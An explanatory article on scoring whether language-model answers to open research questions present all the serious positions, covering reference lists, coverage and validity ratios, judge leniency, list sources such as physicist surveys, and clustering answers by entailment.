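# Measuring whether language model answers to unresolved research questions cover the serious positions

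## What does it mean for an answer to cover the serious positions?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions in prose. If a question has a settled answer, an evaluator can compare the prose with it. But many technical research questions are unresolved, meaning that informed researchers still hold incompatible answers or the evidence is inconclusive. Someone who asks an assistant such a question needs to learn what the rival answers are, and over the past few years researchers have devised several ways to score how many of them a response presents. They designed most of these scores for political and moral questions, so only some of the methods carry over to science.

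### An open question: superconductivity in the cuprates

Cuprates are crystals in which sheets of copper and oxygen alternate with layers of other elements. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found that one of them superconducts, or carries electric current without resistance, at about 30 kelvin. Researchers soon found others that superconduct above 130 kelvin. Superconductivity requires electrons to bind into pairs, even though electrons repel one another. In ordinary metals, vibrations of the crystal bind the pairs. In cuprates, vibrations alone are too weak to do this, and after forty years physicists still disagree about what does.

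Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, sorts the theories into three schools. One attributes the pairing of electrons to fluctuations in spin, the property that makes each electron a tiny magnet. Cuprates superconduct close to the conditions under which they are magnetic, and this school holds that leftover ripples of magnetism bind the electrons, as crystal vibrations do in ordinary metals. In his Nobel lecture, Anthony Leggett raised the difficulty that the ripples belong to the same electrons that form the pairs, so they weaken as more electrons pair up. A rival school argues that repulsion alone can produce pairs, provided that it depends strongly enough on how much momentum the electrons exchange. Its members can explain this clearly only for weakly interacting electrons, and electrons in cuprates interact strongly.

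Philip Anderson proposed superexchange within months of the discovery. Electrons on neighbouring atoms can hop more freely when their spins point in opposite directions, and Anderson held that the resulting attraction forms the electron pairs. In 2022 Shane O'Mahony, Séamus Davis and their collaborators mapped a cuprate crystal atom by atom. They found fewer electron pairs where hopping took more energy, at roughly the rate an earlier calculation had predicted. Quanta Magazine's *High-Temperature Superconductivity Understood at Last* (2022) presented the experiment as nearly settling the matter, but included physicist Ali Yazdani's warning that pair density and hopping energy might be correlated for some other reason. Four years later Bathinda still treats the question as open, and finds it hard to see how superexchange could explain the other families of superconductors that resemble the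 cuprates.

Suppose a student asks an assistant what causes superconductivity in the cuprates, and the answer describes only superexchange and the 2022 experiment. Even if everything it reports about the experiment is accurate, the student comes away with a false belief about the state of the field, and will be puzzled by the next paper that takes spin fluctuations for granted. The omission can also have practical consequences because, as the physicist Jörg Schmalian told Quanta Magazine, the more confident people are in a mechanism, the more natural it is to invest in it further, which is fine if the confidence is justified. Newcomers are poorly placed to notice the omission. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, write that a young scientist entering this field can hardly be sure of having met a balanced mix of perspectives.

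The omission matters more when many researchers consult the same assistant. Ten students who ask ten professors will hear differently slanted accounts and can compare notes. If they all ask one assistant, their answers may share the same gap, which comparing notes will not reveal. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's phrase "illusion of exploratory breadth" to describe researchers believing they are surveying all the possible solutions while they converge on a few.

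It is unclear how far this happens in practice. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews several accounts, all of which predict that research choices will become more correlated as more people rely on one model. But Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a different pattern in code submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The surface form of the code grew more alike, but the contestants' strategies did not. Kaggle scores every entry, however, so a contestant whose assistant suggests a poor approach soon finds out. Nobody can score an explanation of the cuprates that way. Even if reliance on one model does not make research choices more alike, an answer that leaves out live rivals still misinforms the person who reads it.

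### Positions, reference lists and reasonable answers

An evaluator scores an answer by counting positions. A position is a distinct answer to the research question that a serious researcher holds or defends. For example, "Superexchange binds the electron pairs" is a position, while magnetism in the cuprates is a topic, Leggett's objection is an argument, and the 2022 map of electron pairs is evidence.

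Positions are easy to confuse with the evidence for them. Guo and colleagues had twelve experts write questions about cuprates. One was what evidence supports the "quantum critical point" scenario, in which a phase transition at absolute zero governs much of the materials' strange behaviour. The experts listed ten "perspectives" that a full answer should contain, all of them experimental signatures, such as a peak in the specific heat at low temperature. That list suits a question about evidence, but an answer could mention all ten and still present only one position, that the scenario is right.

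A reference list is the set of positions against which an evaluator scores an answer. The usual starting point for deciding which positions belong on it is a definition in *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper about how AI systems might serve people who disagree. *Position* distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The paper calls the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question.

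For research questions, only the evidence part of the test fits. The agreement part fails because much of the public has no view on a topic like electron pairing. Polling physicists instead would measure how popular a mechanism is, and a new proposal backed by one striking experiment may have very few adherents. Counting papers has the same problem, since a thin literature on a mechanism does not imply that the mechanism is wrong (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*). The agreement test can also let in too much. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,941 debatable questions, uses the origin of crop circles as an illustration, and one of the viewpoints it includes is that extraterrestrial beings made them. Many people might agree with that, but their agreement gives a physicist or an agronomist no reason to put it on a reference list.

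Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a political example, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Evidence about traffic bears on that question, but no experiment can determine how much residents ought to value quiet over parking, so we have to rely mostly on the agreement test. For the cuprates, by contrast, an experiment could in principle decide the question. Because the definition includes the word "inconclusive", a reference list for a research question is valid only as of a particular date. Once the evidence for a mechanism becomes conclusive, that mechanism moves from the reasonable answers to the correct ones, and an assistant that still presents rival mechanisms as live options serves its readers poorly.

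Overton pluralism requires an answer to present every reasonable position, however few people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues also define distributional pluralism, which requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 per cent of the population favours an answer, about 30 per cent of the model's responses should favour it too.

### Coverage and validity

Answers usually present some positions but not all, so evaluators need to measure the degree of coverage. In their survey of the field up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani give two ratios. *R* is the set of positions on the reference list, *A* is the set of positions in the answer, and *A* ∩ *R* is the set of positions in both.

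$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

Coverage is the share of positions on the reference list that the answer presents. Validity is the share of positions in the answer that are on the reference list. (Readers who know information retrieval will recognise recall and precision.)

Cheng and colleagues distinguish nine superconducting mechanisms. Suppose a reference list has that many positions, and an assistant's answer presents five positions, four of which are on the list. Its coverage is 4/9 = 0.44 because it omits five listed positions, and its validity is 4/5 = 0.80 because one of its positions is not on the list. The validity score doesn't show whether the assistant made up that position or whoever compiled the list overlooked a real proposal.

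Neither ratio is much use without the other. The superexchange-only answer from earlier presents one position, which is on the list, so its validity is 1.00 but its coverage is 1/9 = 0.11. A model can have the opposite problem if it lists every position it can generate. An answer with eighteen positions, including all nine on the list, has coverage 1.00 but validity 0.50, and a student would have to work out without help which half to take seriously.

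The counts also depend on recognising when two sentences express the same position, which is why Wu and Bodhwani ask for deduplication. Suppose the five-position answer describes superexchange twice in different words and an evaluator counts each description as a position. The answer then appears to contain six positions, five of them on the list, and validity rises from 0.80 to 5/6 = 0.83 although the reader has learned nothing more. Coverage stays at 4/9 if the evaluator counts along the list, because superexchange has only one entry there. If the evaluator has no list and counts the positions in the answer, the repetition raises the count from five to six.

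Both ratios count every position equally unless the evaluator weights positions by their support. Without weights, a mechanism that most specialists favour counts as much as one with a handful of defenders.

### Correctness, neutrality and admitting a dispute

This arithmetic can be done without knowing what binds electrons in the cuprates. Judging whether an answer to an open question is correct is harder, because there is no answer key. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tested whether models could solve them. Other models looked for errors in the proposed solutions, and human experts made the final judgment. The automatic checks can rule out wrong solutions but cannot establish that a solution is right.

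Coverage does not measure correctness. If superexchange turns out to be the cause, the answer with coverage 0.11 will have been correct. An answer with coverage 1.00 might endorse no mechanism, or the wrong one. A coverage score is therefore of little use to a researcher who wants a solution, but it is useful to a newcomer who wants to know what the candidates are.

An answer can sound neutral without covering the serious positions. One that says only that "electronic interactions are thought to play an important role" is even-handed but presents no position. An essay arguing for superexchange, on the other hand, would score well on coverage if it set out every rival fairly before arguing against it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a score for coverage of viewpoints, for seven models and 15 questions about American politics, with other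 researchers' ratings of how partisan the same models seemed to readers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that coverage makes an answer look biased. It does give some reason not to use a neutral-sounding style as a stand-in for coverage.

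People are perhaps most likely to mistake an admission that a dispute exists for coverage of the positions in it. "Physicists still debate the mechanism" is true and useful, but it presents no positions. Xu and colleagues score the two separately. To measure what they call dispute awareness, they have a model judge whether each answer acknowledges that the question is debatable. To measure the range of perspectives, they store several partial answers to each question, each consisting of a brief statement of one point of view and a long explanation of it. They then measure how predictable these partial answers become to a small language model that has just read the answer being tested. The partial answers become more predictable when the tested answer contains more of their content.

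Xu and colleagues ran twelve models, all but one of them from 2024, through both tests. Every model, including those small enough to run on a phone, acknowledged the dispute in more than 70 per cent of its answers. The models differed much more in the range of perspectives they presented. The researchers estimated that the weakest model's answers were around three to nine times worse than the best model's at recovering what the stored texts contain. Models that acknowledged disputes more often also tended to present more of the perspectives. But this correlation is across models, so an evaluator can infer little from it about whether a particular answer that opens with "this remains controversial" goes on to say what the controversy is about.

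### Entailment, judges and the steps of scoring

Matching means deciding whether a given answer contains a given position. Comparing strings of words does not work, because the same position can be phrased in many ways.

Two statements express the same position if each entails the other. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. For example, "Superexchange is the main cause of pairing in the cuprates" entails "Crystal vibrations are not the main cause of pairing in the cuprates". The second does not entail the first, because someone who thinks spin fluctuations are the main cause would accept the second and reject the first. But "Superexchange is the main cause of pairing in the cuprates" and "In the cuprates, electrons pair up mainly because of superexchange" entail each other, so they express the same position. Researchers train models to predict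 whether one text entails another, and Sorensen and colleagues suggested using such a model to detect which answers a response contains.

The other tool is a judge, a language model that an evaluator asks to grade or match another model's answer. The evaluator gives it the question, the answer and a written instruction, for instance to output "yes" if the answer presents superexchange as a possible cause and "no" otherwise. A judge is more flexible than an entailment model because the instruction can spell out what should count. But it is prone to leniency, which means counting a related statement as a match for a position the statement does not express. For example, a lenient judge may count the statement that cuprates are close to being magnetic as a match for the spin-fluctuation theory. In the nine-position example, one such mistake would raise coverage from 0.44 to 0.56.

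Researchers have used these tools to build three scoring methods. All three involve obtaining a set of positions, matching them to answers and combining the matches into a number, but they differ in how these steps are done.

In clustering by entailment, the evaluator collects many answers, groups statements that entail each other and counts the groups. The positions come from the answers themselves. The method suits, for example, the aim of *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which was to measure the variety of claims in a set of model outputs. A position that no answer mentions never forms a group, so the count cannot show which positions are missing.

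Checking an answer against a written list reveals omissions because the positions come from a separate source. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) describes PluralEval, a tool that splits people's replies in online discussions into separate claims and tests whether a model's answer covers them. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a model does the matching, so a judge can be part of this method as well as a method by itself.

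An evaluator who relies on a judge alone gives the judge the whole answer and asks for an overall rating of how well it represents the competing views. No one has to write the positions down. The rating therefore depends on what the judge learned about the debate in training, and if that did not include a particular mechanism, the judge will not mark an answer down for omitting it.

The arithmetic and the matching carry over from politics to physics fairly easily, but the method of obtaining the positions does not. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that people could discuss without specialised knowledge and derived the viewpoints from a sample of the American public, which would have ruled out questions about the cuprates. For a research question, the positions have to come from specialists, the literature or a language model trained on the literature. The language model is by far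 the cheapest source, but it risks circularity, in which a score depends on the same model, or the same kind of model, as the one being scored. If a model omits from its answer the proposal that plasmons, collective oscillations of the electrons' charge, cause the pairing, it will probably also omit that proposal from any reference list it writes. The omission would then not lower the answer's coverage score.

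## Who decides which positions belong on the list?

The same answer can score well against one reference list and badly against another. Specialists can write the list, or an evaluator can take it from a survey of researchers, a review article, a large body of papers, a crowd or a language model. These sources differ greatly in cost and tend to miss different positions.

### Asking researchers

Specialists know which proposals their colleagues still defend, including some that are hard to find in print. But few people are qualified, their time is expensive, and a new question may need a new panel. Guo and colleagues needed twelve experts for the cuprates alone. A small panel may also include nobody from a minority school of thought.

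Physicists agree on the equations of quantum mechanics but not on what they imply about reality, and they call the rival accounts interpretations. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll that gave 33 participants at a 2011 conference twelve possible answers to a question about their favourite interpretation. According to Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*, none of them preferred Bohmian mechanics, in which particles follow definite paths guided by a wave. In Nature's 2025 survey of 1,101 researchers, 7 per cent preferred it.

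If 7 per cent of a field holds a view, a randomly chosen panel of 33 has a 9 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it (0.93³³ = 0.09). For a panel of 12, the chance is 42 per cent. Specialists can name positions they reject, so a panel will miss fewer positions if the evaluator asks its members which ones anyone serious defends, and not just which ones they believe.

Using a published survey takes the evaluator almost no effort, and the results show how much support each answer option has. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the results of the Nature survey. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put ten open questions to 1,675 people, mostly readers of Physics Magazine and members of the American Physical Society. Both surveys asked about interpretations of quantum mechanics.

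| Interpretation | What it holds | Nature | Physics Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A system has definite properties only when someone measures it | 36% | 35.7% |
| Epistemic | Quantum states represent information, not physical reality | 17% | 9.2% (QBism, one version) |
| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% | not offered |
| Many worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe | 15%, jointly with consistent histories | 11.0% |
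| Consistent histories | There are rules for which classical questions one can ask of a quantum system | see above | 5.2% |
| Bohmian | Particles follow definite paths guided by a wave | 7% | 5.8% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Quantum states sometimes become definite without a measurement | 4% | 6.5% |
| Superdeterministic | Hidden factors fix both the outcome and the choice of measurement | 1% | not offered |
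| Retrocausal | Later events influence earlier ones | under 1% | not offered |
| Other, none or no opinion | | 16% | 26.6% |

The table already supplies most of a reference list. But a survey can miss a position if its organisers don't offer it as an option. Nature combined consistent histories and many worlds in one option, then published a correction because consistent histories does not involve branching worlds. Only three respondents wrote in consistent histories as their preference. When Physics Magazine offered it separately, 87 people chose it. An evaluator who copied Nature's options would have had no entry for a view favoured by about one in twenty physicists in the Physics Magazine survey.

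The percentages are less dependable than the options. Nature contacted 15,582 physicists and 7 per cent replied, according to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025). The Physics Magazine survey was open to anyone who found it. Many respondents had thought little about the question. Only 24 per cent of Nature's respondents believed their chosen interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or merely useful. Among those who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics, support for Copenhagen fell to 20 per cent. An evaluator who wants to weight positions by support must therefore decide whether to count everyone who uses the theory or only those who study its foundations or philosophy.

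Most research questions have no such survey. In AI safety, for instance, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research topics rather than positions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and which arguments changed their minds. Its results are a good source of arguments and objections, but they don't list rival answers to a technical question.

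### Using the literature

Consulting a recent review article takes little more effort than consulting a survey, and a good review explains the positions as well as naming them. But one small group of authors chose what to include. *Comparing theories of consciousness* describes two reviews that reached opposite conclusions from similar evidence about which brain activity accompanies conscious experience. An evaluator who consulted only one of them might have thought that a competing position still under debate had been refuted.

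A systematic review follows search rules set in advance, so it depends less on taste, but it takes far more work. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (Sattin, Magnani and colleagues, 2021) began with 21,661 records and ended with 68 articles, which described 29 theories. One person screened every title and abstract, a second checked a fifth of them, and others read the full texts. The search covered 2007 to 2017, so the list was some years out of date when it appeared.

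Software can do much of this reading. Cheng and colleagues did it for superconductivity, starting with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 that contained related keywords. From each year they kept the 10 per cent with the most citations, about 17,937 papers. A program called BERTopic then grouped abstracts with similar meanings and extracted candidate topics. Physicists repeatedly merged and refined these until they had nine mechanisms:

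- coupling between electrons and crystal vibrations
- bipolarons, pairs of electrons bound by the distortions they cause in the crystal
- antiferromagnetic fluctuations, in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions
- ferromagnetic fluctuations, in which they tend to point the same way
- fluctuations in charge density waves, which are regular ripples in the density of electrons
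- nematic fluctuations, in which the electrons favour one direction in the crystal
- plasmon fluctuations
- pure electron correlation, in which repulsion between electrons does the work
- spin liquids, in which the spins stay disordered even at very low temperatures

The language model GPT-5 mini scored how far each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). Experts guided it with about 25 scored abstracts, including some that supported no mechanism. About 30 per cent of the papers (5,446) had a non-zero score for at least one mechanism. These papers had 9,740 non-zero scores in total, an average of 1.79 mechanisms per paper. Many papers evidently give some support to several mechanisms, so the counts for different mechanisms overlap, unlike votes in a survey where each person picks one option.

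The researchers tested the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers. They reworded the examples, paraphrased the abstracts, varied the randomness of the model's word choice, and ran the task with five OpenAI models. The overall pattern of scores changed little. Changing the model produced the most disagreement.

These tests are encouraging but narrow. If 30 per cent of papers support any mechanism, a sample of 50 contains about fifteen that do, which is very few for judging how reliably a model detects rare positions such as plasmons. All five models came from one company. A model can also give the same wrong score every time, so stable scores are not necessarily accurate. Because the tests kept the nine mechanisms fixed, they cannot show whether the list is complete.

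The list may have gaps. Keeping only highly cited papers removes neglected proposals before the software looks for topics, and reading only abstracts misses whatever appears elsewhere in a paper. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) notes that authors often paraphrase a hypothesis across several sections. It also found that models extract statistical evidence with only moderate accuracy even when given the right passages, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) between 0.47 and 0.55.

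The nine mechanisms would also need editing to serve as a list for the cuprates. They cover every family of superconductors, including ordinary metals, where crystal vibrations are the accepted explanation. None of them is called superexchange. Cheng and colleagues place Anderson's resonating valence bond theory, in which superexchange forms the pairs, under spin liquids. An evaluator matching an answer about superexchange might choose spin liquids, antiferromagnetic fluctuations, or pure electron correlation. Mining saves specialists a great deal of reading, but they still have to define the positions.

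### Why frequent positions are not always the serious ones

Mining also produces a count of papers for each position. This count depends on much besides the strength of the case for the position, so it is not a reliable way to choose which positions to keep.

The number of papers supporting a position depends partly on what researchers choose to study. Cheng and colleagues' collection contains far more work on some materials than on others, and a mechanism that suits a popular material gets more papers. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* describes an analysis by Yaron and colleagues of studies whose results were interpreted in terms of four leading theories of consciousness. They could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone. If so, a count of supporting papers may largely measure how many laboratories use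 each theory's favoured methods.

In Sattin and colleagues' review, quantum theories of consciousness had the most articles, twelve, partly because the reviewers counted several quantum theories as one group. Global workspace theory had nine and integrated information theory eight, although both are among the theories neuroscientists test most. Eighteen of the 29 theories had only one article each, so requiring two would have removed most of the list regardless of the theories' merit.

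Weighting the papers does not solve the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Cheng and colleagues tried a formula that favours highly cited papers and newer techniques:

$$O_i^* = Z \, O_i \, C_i \, \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-\alpha(T-t_j)}$$

Here *O* is paper *i*'s original score for a mechanism, *C* is its number of citations and *N* is the number of types of evidence it uses. Each type *j* dates from year *t*, *T* is 2026, and *Z* is a constant that keeps the totals comparable. The researchers set *α* to 0.05, so a technique from 2006 has a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37 and one from 1986 has a weight of e⁻² = 0.14. With these weights, charge density waves gained support as an explanation of the cuprates, although the papers had not changed. A different value of *α* would have given different results.

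A safer method is to find candidate positions in the literature and then check whether each still has real evidence behind it. An abandoned proposal may not, even if it has hundreds of old papers.

### Crowds and language models

Crowds, such as those in the online discussions PluralEval draws on, are cheaper than specialists and raise views that specialists might dismiss, which is valuable for political questions. On technical questions, the positions a crowd knows will mostly be those covered in the news.

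Using a language model to write the list is cheaper still, but the list will tend to omit the same positions as the model's answers. Combining lists from several models helps only if they omit different positions.

Asking people to check a model's list does not fully solve the problem either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that even a diverse group of raters cannot reveal an omission if they only judge the candidates they are shown. They recommend looking for positions missing from common model outputs, and recording who proposed each position, who validated it and where the validators disagreed. For a research question, a practical compromise is to let a model and a literature search propose candidates, then ask a few specialists from rival schools what is missing before asking what to remove.

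### Splitting and merging positions

Even evaluators who agree on what researchers believe can divide those beliefs into different numbers of positions. Bathinda sorts theories of the cuprates into three schools, while Cheng and colleagues list nine mechanisms. How finely the list divides the positions can change a score more than a real difference between two answers.

An evaluator might list six interpretations of quantum mechanics: Copenhagen, epistemic, many worlds, consistent histories, Bohmian and spontaneous collapse. An answer that presents the first three has coverage 3/6 = 0.50. The evaluator could instead split the epistemic entry into QBism and relational quantum mechanics, both of which Gibney's article classes as epistemic, and other information-based approaches. The list would then have eight entries, and the score would depend on how the answer described the epistemic view.

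| What the answer includes besides Copenhagen and many worlds | Six entries | Eight entries |
|---|---|---|
| All three epistemic versions | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| QBism only | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| The epistemic view in general, with no version named | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Bohmian mechanics and no epistemic view | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

The third row shows the score under strict matching. A lenient judge might count the general description as a match for all three versions, which would raise the score from 0.25 to 0.63. Splitting a position therefore makes the score depend more on how lenient the judge is, because one lenient decision can add three matches.

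How finely to divide the positions often depends on the wording of the question. Afshordi and colleagues asked what becomes of the information that falls into a black hole. Of their respondents, 30.5 per cent thought that it survives in the radiation the black hole emits, 23.7 per cent that it survives in a remnant of the black hole, and 18.8 per cent that it is lost. The first two groups, together 54.2 per cent of respondents, agree that the information survives but disagree about how. An answer that describes only radiation and loss therefore has coverage 2/2 = 1.00 if the question is whether the information survives, but 2/3 = 0.67 if the question is what happens to it.

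When both levels matter, the evaluator can keep the broad entry and divide its weight among the versions. Each epistemic version then counts for one third, and the total stays at six. The answer that mentions only QBism scores (2 + 1/3)/6 = 0.39, because it omits two versions. The answer with Bohmian mechanics stays at 0.50, so an answer no longer loses more for omitting a position when that position is split. The evaluator still has to choose the broad entries, and supporters of some entries disagree among themselves. Among Nature's respondents who favoured Copenhagen, 29 per cent thought that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, represents something real, and 63 per cent thought that it represents only information.

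### Where to draw the line at fringe views

An evaluator with survey data could require a minimum level of support before listing a position. Afshordi and colleagues asked survey respondents for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. String theory received 18.9 per cent, the view that gravity is not quantum 17.7 per cent, and loop quantum gravity 12.7 per cent. Support was lower for asymptotic safety (5.3 per cent), causal sets (2.8), Hořava–Lifshitz gravity (1.3) and causal dynamical triangulations (1.0).

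Suppose an answer presents string theory, loop quantum gravity and causal dynamical triangulations. With no threshold, its coverage is 3/7 = 0.43 and its validity is 1.00. With a threshold of 5 per cent, four positions remain on the list, including two of the answer's three, so coverage rises to 2/4 = 0.50 and validity falls to 2/3 = 0.67. With a threshold of 10 per cent, coverage reaches 2/3 = 0.67. The threshold makes the answer look more complete, but it also makes one of the theories look as if it does not belong.

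With a 5 per cent threshold, chance can decide whether a position makes the list. Asymptotic safety received 5.3 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, so a repeat of the survey might put it below 5. A more serious problem is that support among physicists in general is a poor measure of whether specialists take a view seriously. On another question in the same survey, 8.9 per cent said that an intelligent designer explains the values of the physical constants. The threshold would include that explanation and exclude causal sets, a worked-out approach to quantum gravity that few physicists outside the area have reason to study.

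Weighting positions by support avoids a sharp cut-off. With the seven percentages as weights, an answer that includes only string theory and loop quantum gravity scores 31.6/59.7 = 0.53, compared with 2/7 = 0.29 when all positions count equally. But an assistant could then omit all four of the less popular theories and lower its score by only 0.17. Someone who wants to know which ideas dominate might accept that, but someone who wants every serious idea should count positions equally and let specialists exclude fringe positions based on the evidence. Reporting the score with and without the disputed entries would show how much they affect it.

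### Keeping evidence off the list

A list can also go wrong by counting evidence for a position as a position itself. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by recording 37 types of evidence separately from their nine mechanisms. They found, for example, that papers supporting antiferromagnetic fluctuations relied especially on neutron scattering, in which physicists fire neutrons at a crystal to detect its magnetism.

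Suppose an evaluator adds three findings from neutron scattering to the list of nine mechanisms, making twelve entries. An answer that presents one mechanism, antiferromagnetic fluctuations, and all three findings would score 4/12 = 0.33. So would an answer that presents four rival mechanisms and none of the findings. On the original list, they would have scored 1/9 = 0.11 and 4/9 = 0.44. Adding the findings therefore gives a well-supported case for one side the same score as an account of the debate.

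A statement counts as evidence rather than a position if a supporter of a rival position could accept it without changing sides. For example, a physicist who favours plasmons as the main cause of pairing in the cuprates can accept that neutrons reveal magnetic fluctuations in these materials, but not that the fluctuations are the main cause of pairing. The first statement is therefore evidence, and the second is a position.

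Which positions belong on the list depends on the question. Two methods of measuring how fast the universe expands give different values, and 16.7 per cent of Afshordi and colleagues' respondents attributed this to errors in the data from supernovae, or exploding stars. That is one of the main positions on why the measurements disagree, but in a debate about what dark energy is, it would be an argument about the evidence rather than a position.

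People can also hold several positions at once. In the same survey, the most popular explanation for the unexpectedly fast rotation of galaxies, at 20.6 per cent, was a hybrid of the listed options. A specific combination that researchers defend deserves its own entry. But the survey's hybrid option does not specify which explanations to combine, so an evaluator could not match it to an answer.

### When a question is settled

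A correct list of positions becomes wrong when someone answers the question. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) show how often this now happens, at least in mathematics. They gathered 12,151 records of open research problems, 93.4 per cent of them mathematical. They also identified 110 problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. In the published solutions to 55 of these, an AI system is credited with the key mathematics. For 76 of the 110, evidence of a solution appeared after June, so a list of open questions compiled at midyear would have needed many corrections by October.

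One of the solved problems is whether ζ(5), the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + …, is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. While the question was open, a reference list would have had two positions, yes and no. If nobody updates that list, an outdated answer that presents both positions as still possible gets higher coverage (2/2 = 1.00) than one that gives only the proven result (1/2 = 0.50). On an updated list with a single entry, both answers have coverage 1.00, but the outdated one has validity 0.50.

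Even careful curators miss such changes. When Yao and colleagues reviewed their earlier collection of 90 problems, they found that four marked as open had been solved during 2026. They also removed a problem whose answer was already in the literature. In their larger collection, they date each record's status, and "open" means only that the original source called the problem open on that date. They label a problem "unassessed" if the source makes no current claim, as is the case for 46.0 per cent of the records. Reference lists could adopt both practices. A list written by a language model especially needs a date, because it may omit results published after the model was trained.

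Outside mathematics, questions seldom close on a single day, but support for a position can still shift quickly. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025), in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, surveyed 85 participants at a conference in 2024. The most popular explanation for the universe's accelerating expansion, with 38 per cent, was a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density never changes. Dark energy that varies over time had 16 per cent. In the Physics Magazine survey a year later, the two had 24.0 and 25.9 per cent respectively. New observations that hint at varying dark energy may explain part of the shift, although the second survey also reached a much broader group of physicists. Both positions belong on the list in either year, but an evaluator who still weighted them by the 2024 figures would give the cosmological constant more than twice the weight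 of varying dark energy, even though the two had similar support in the later survey.

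## What can clustering answers by entailment show?

Clustering by entailment takes its positions from the model's answers, so nobody has to write or update a reference list. But the number of clusters measures how varied the model's answers are, which may have little to do with how varied the views in the field are.

### How the grouping works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample many answers. Language models choose words partly at random, so one question can produce different answers.
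2. Split long answers into single claims, usually with the help of another language model.
3. Test pairs of claims for mutual entailment.
4. Group the claims greedily. The program takes them one at a time. If a claim and a member of an existing group entail each other, the claim joins that group. If not, it starts a new one. The program never goes back to revise a placement.
5. Count the groups, and the claims in each.

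Suppose an assistant's answers about the cuprates yield four claims. "Superexchange binds the electron pairs" and "In the cuprates, electrons pair up through superexchange" go in one group. "Spin fluctuations bind the electron pairs" goes in a second, and "Crystal vibrations are too weak to bind the pairs" goes in a third. The count is three, but the assistant has named only two positions, because the last claim is a premise that supporters of both accept.

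The test has to take the question into account. "Superexchange" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What binds the electron pairs?" it means the same as the full sentence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced this way of grouping answers in *Semantic Uncertainty* and attached the question to each answer before testing it. They also labelled 300 model answers by hand. Their entailment model judged equivalence correctly 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. Those answers were short and factual, which makes them easier to compare than scientific explanations. Even an error rate of 7.3 per cent would mean about three wrong decisions for ten answers if the program tested all 45 pairs.

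### From uncertainty to variety

Kuhn and his co-authors wanted to know when a model is unsure of an answer. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when one outcome is nearly certain and high when many outcomes are about equally likely. If outcome *i* has probability *p*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If these count as three different outcomes, their entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". When the program groups the two Paris answers, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy of the grouped answers semantic entropy.

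*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses clustering by entailment to find wrong answers that change when the model answers the same question again. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct variant and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time. When entropy was calculated without grouping answers by meaning, the figure was 69 per cent. The method does not detect errors that the model makes every time.

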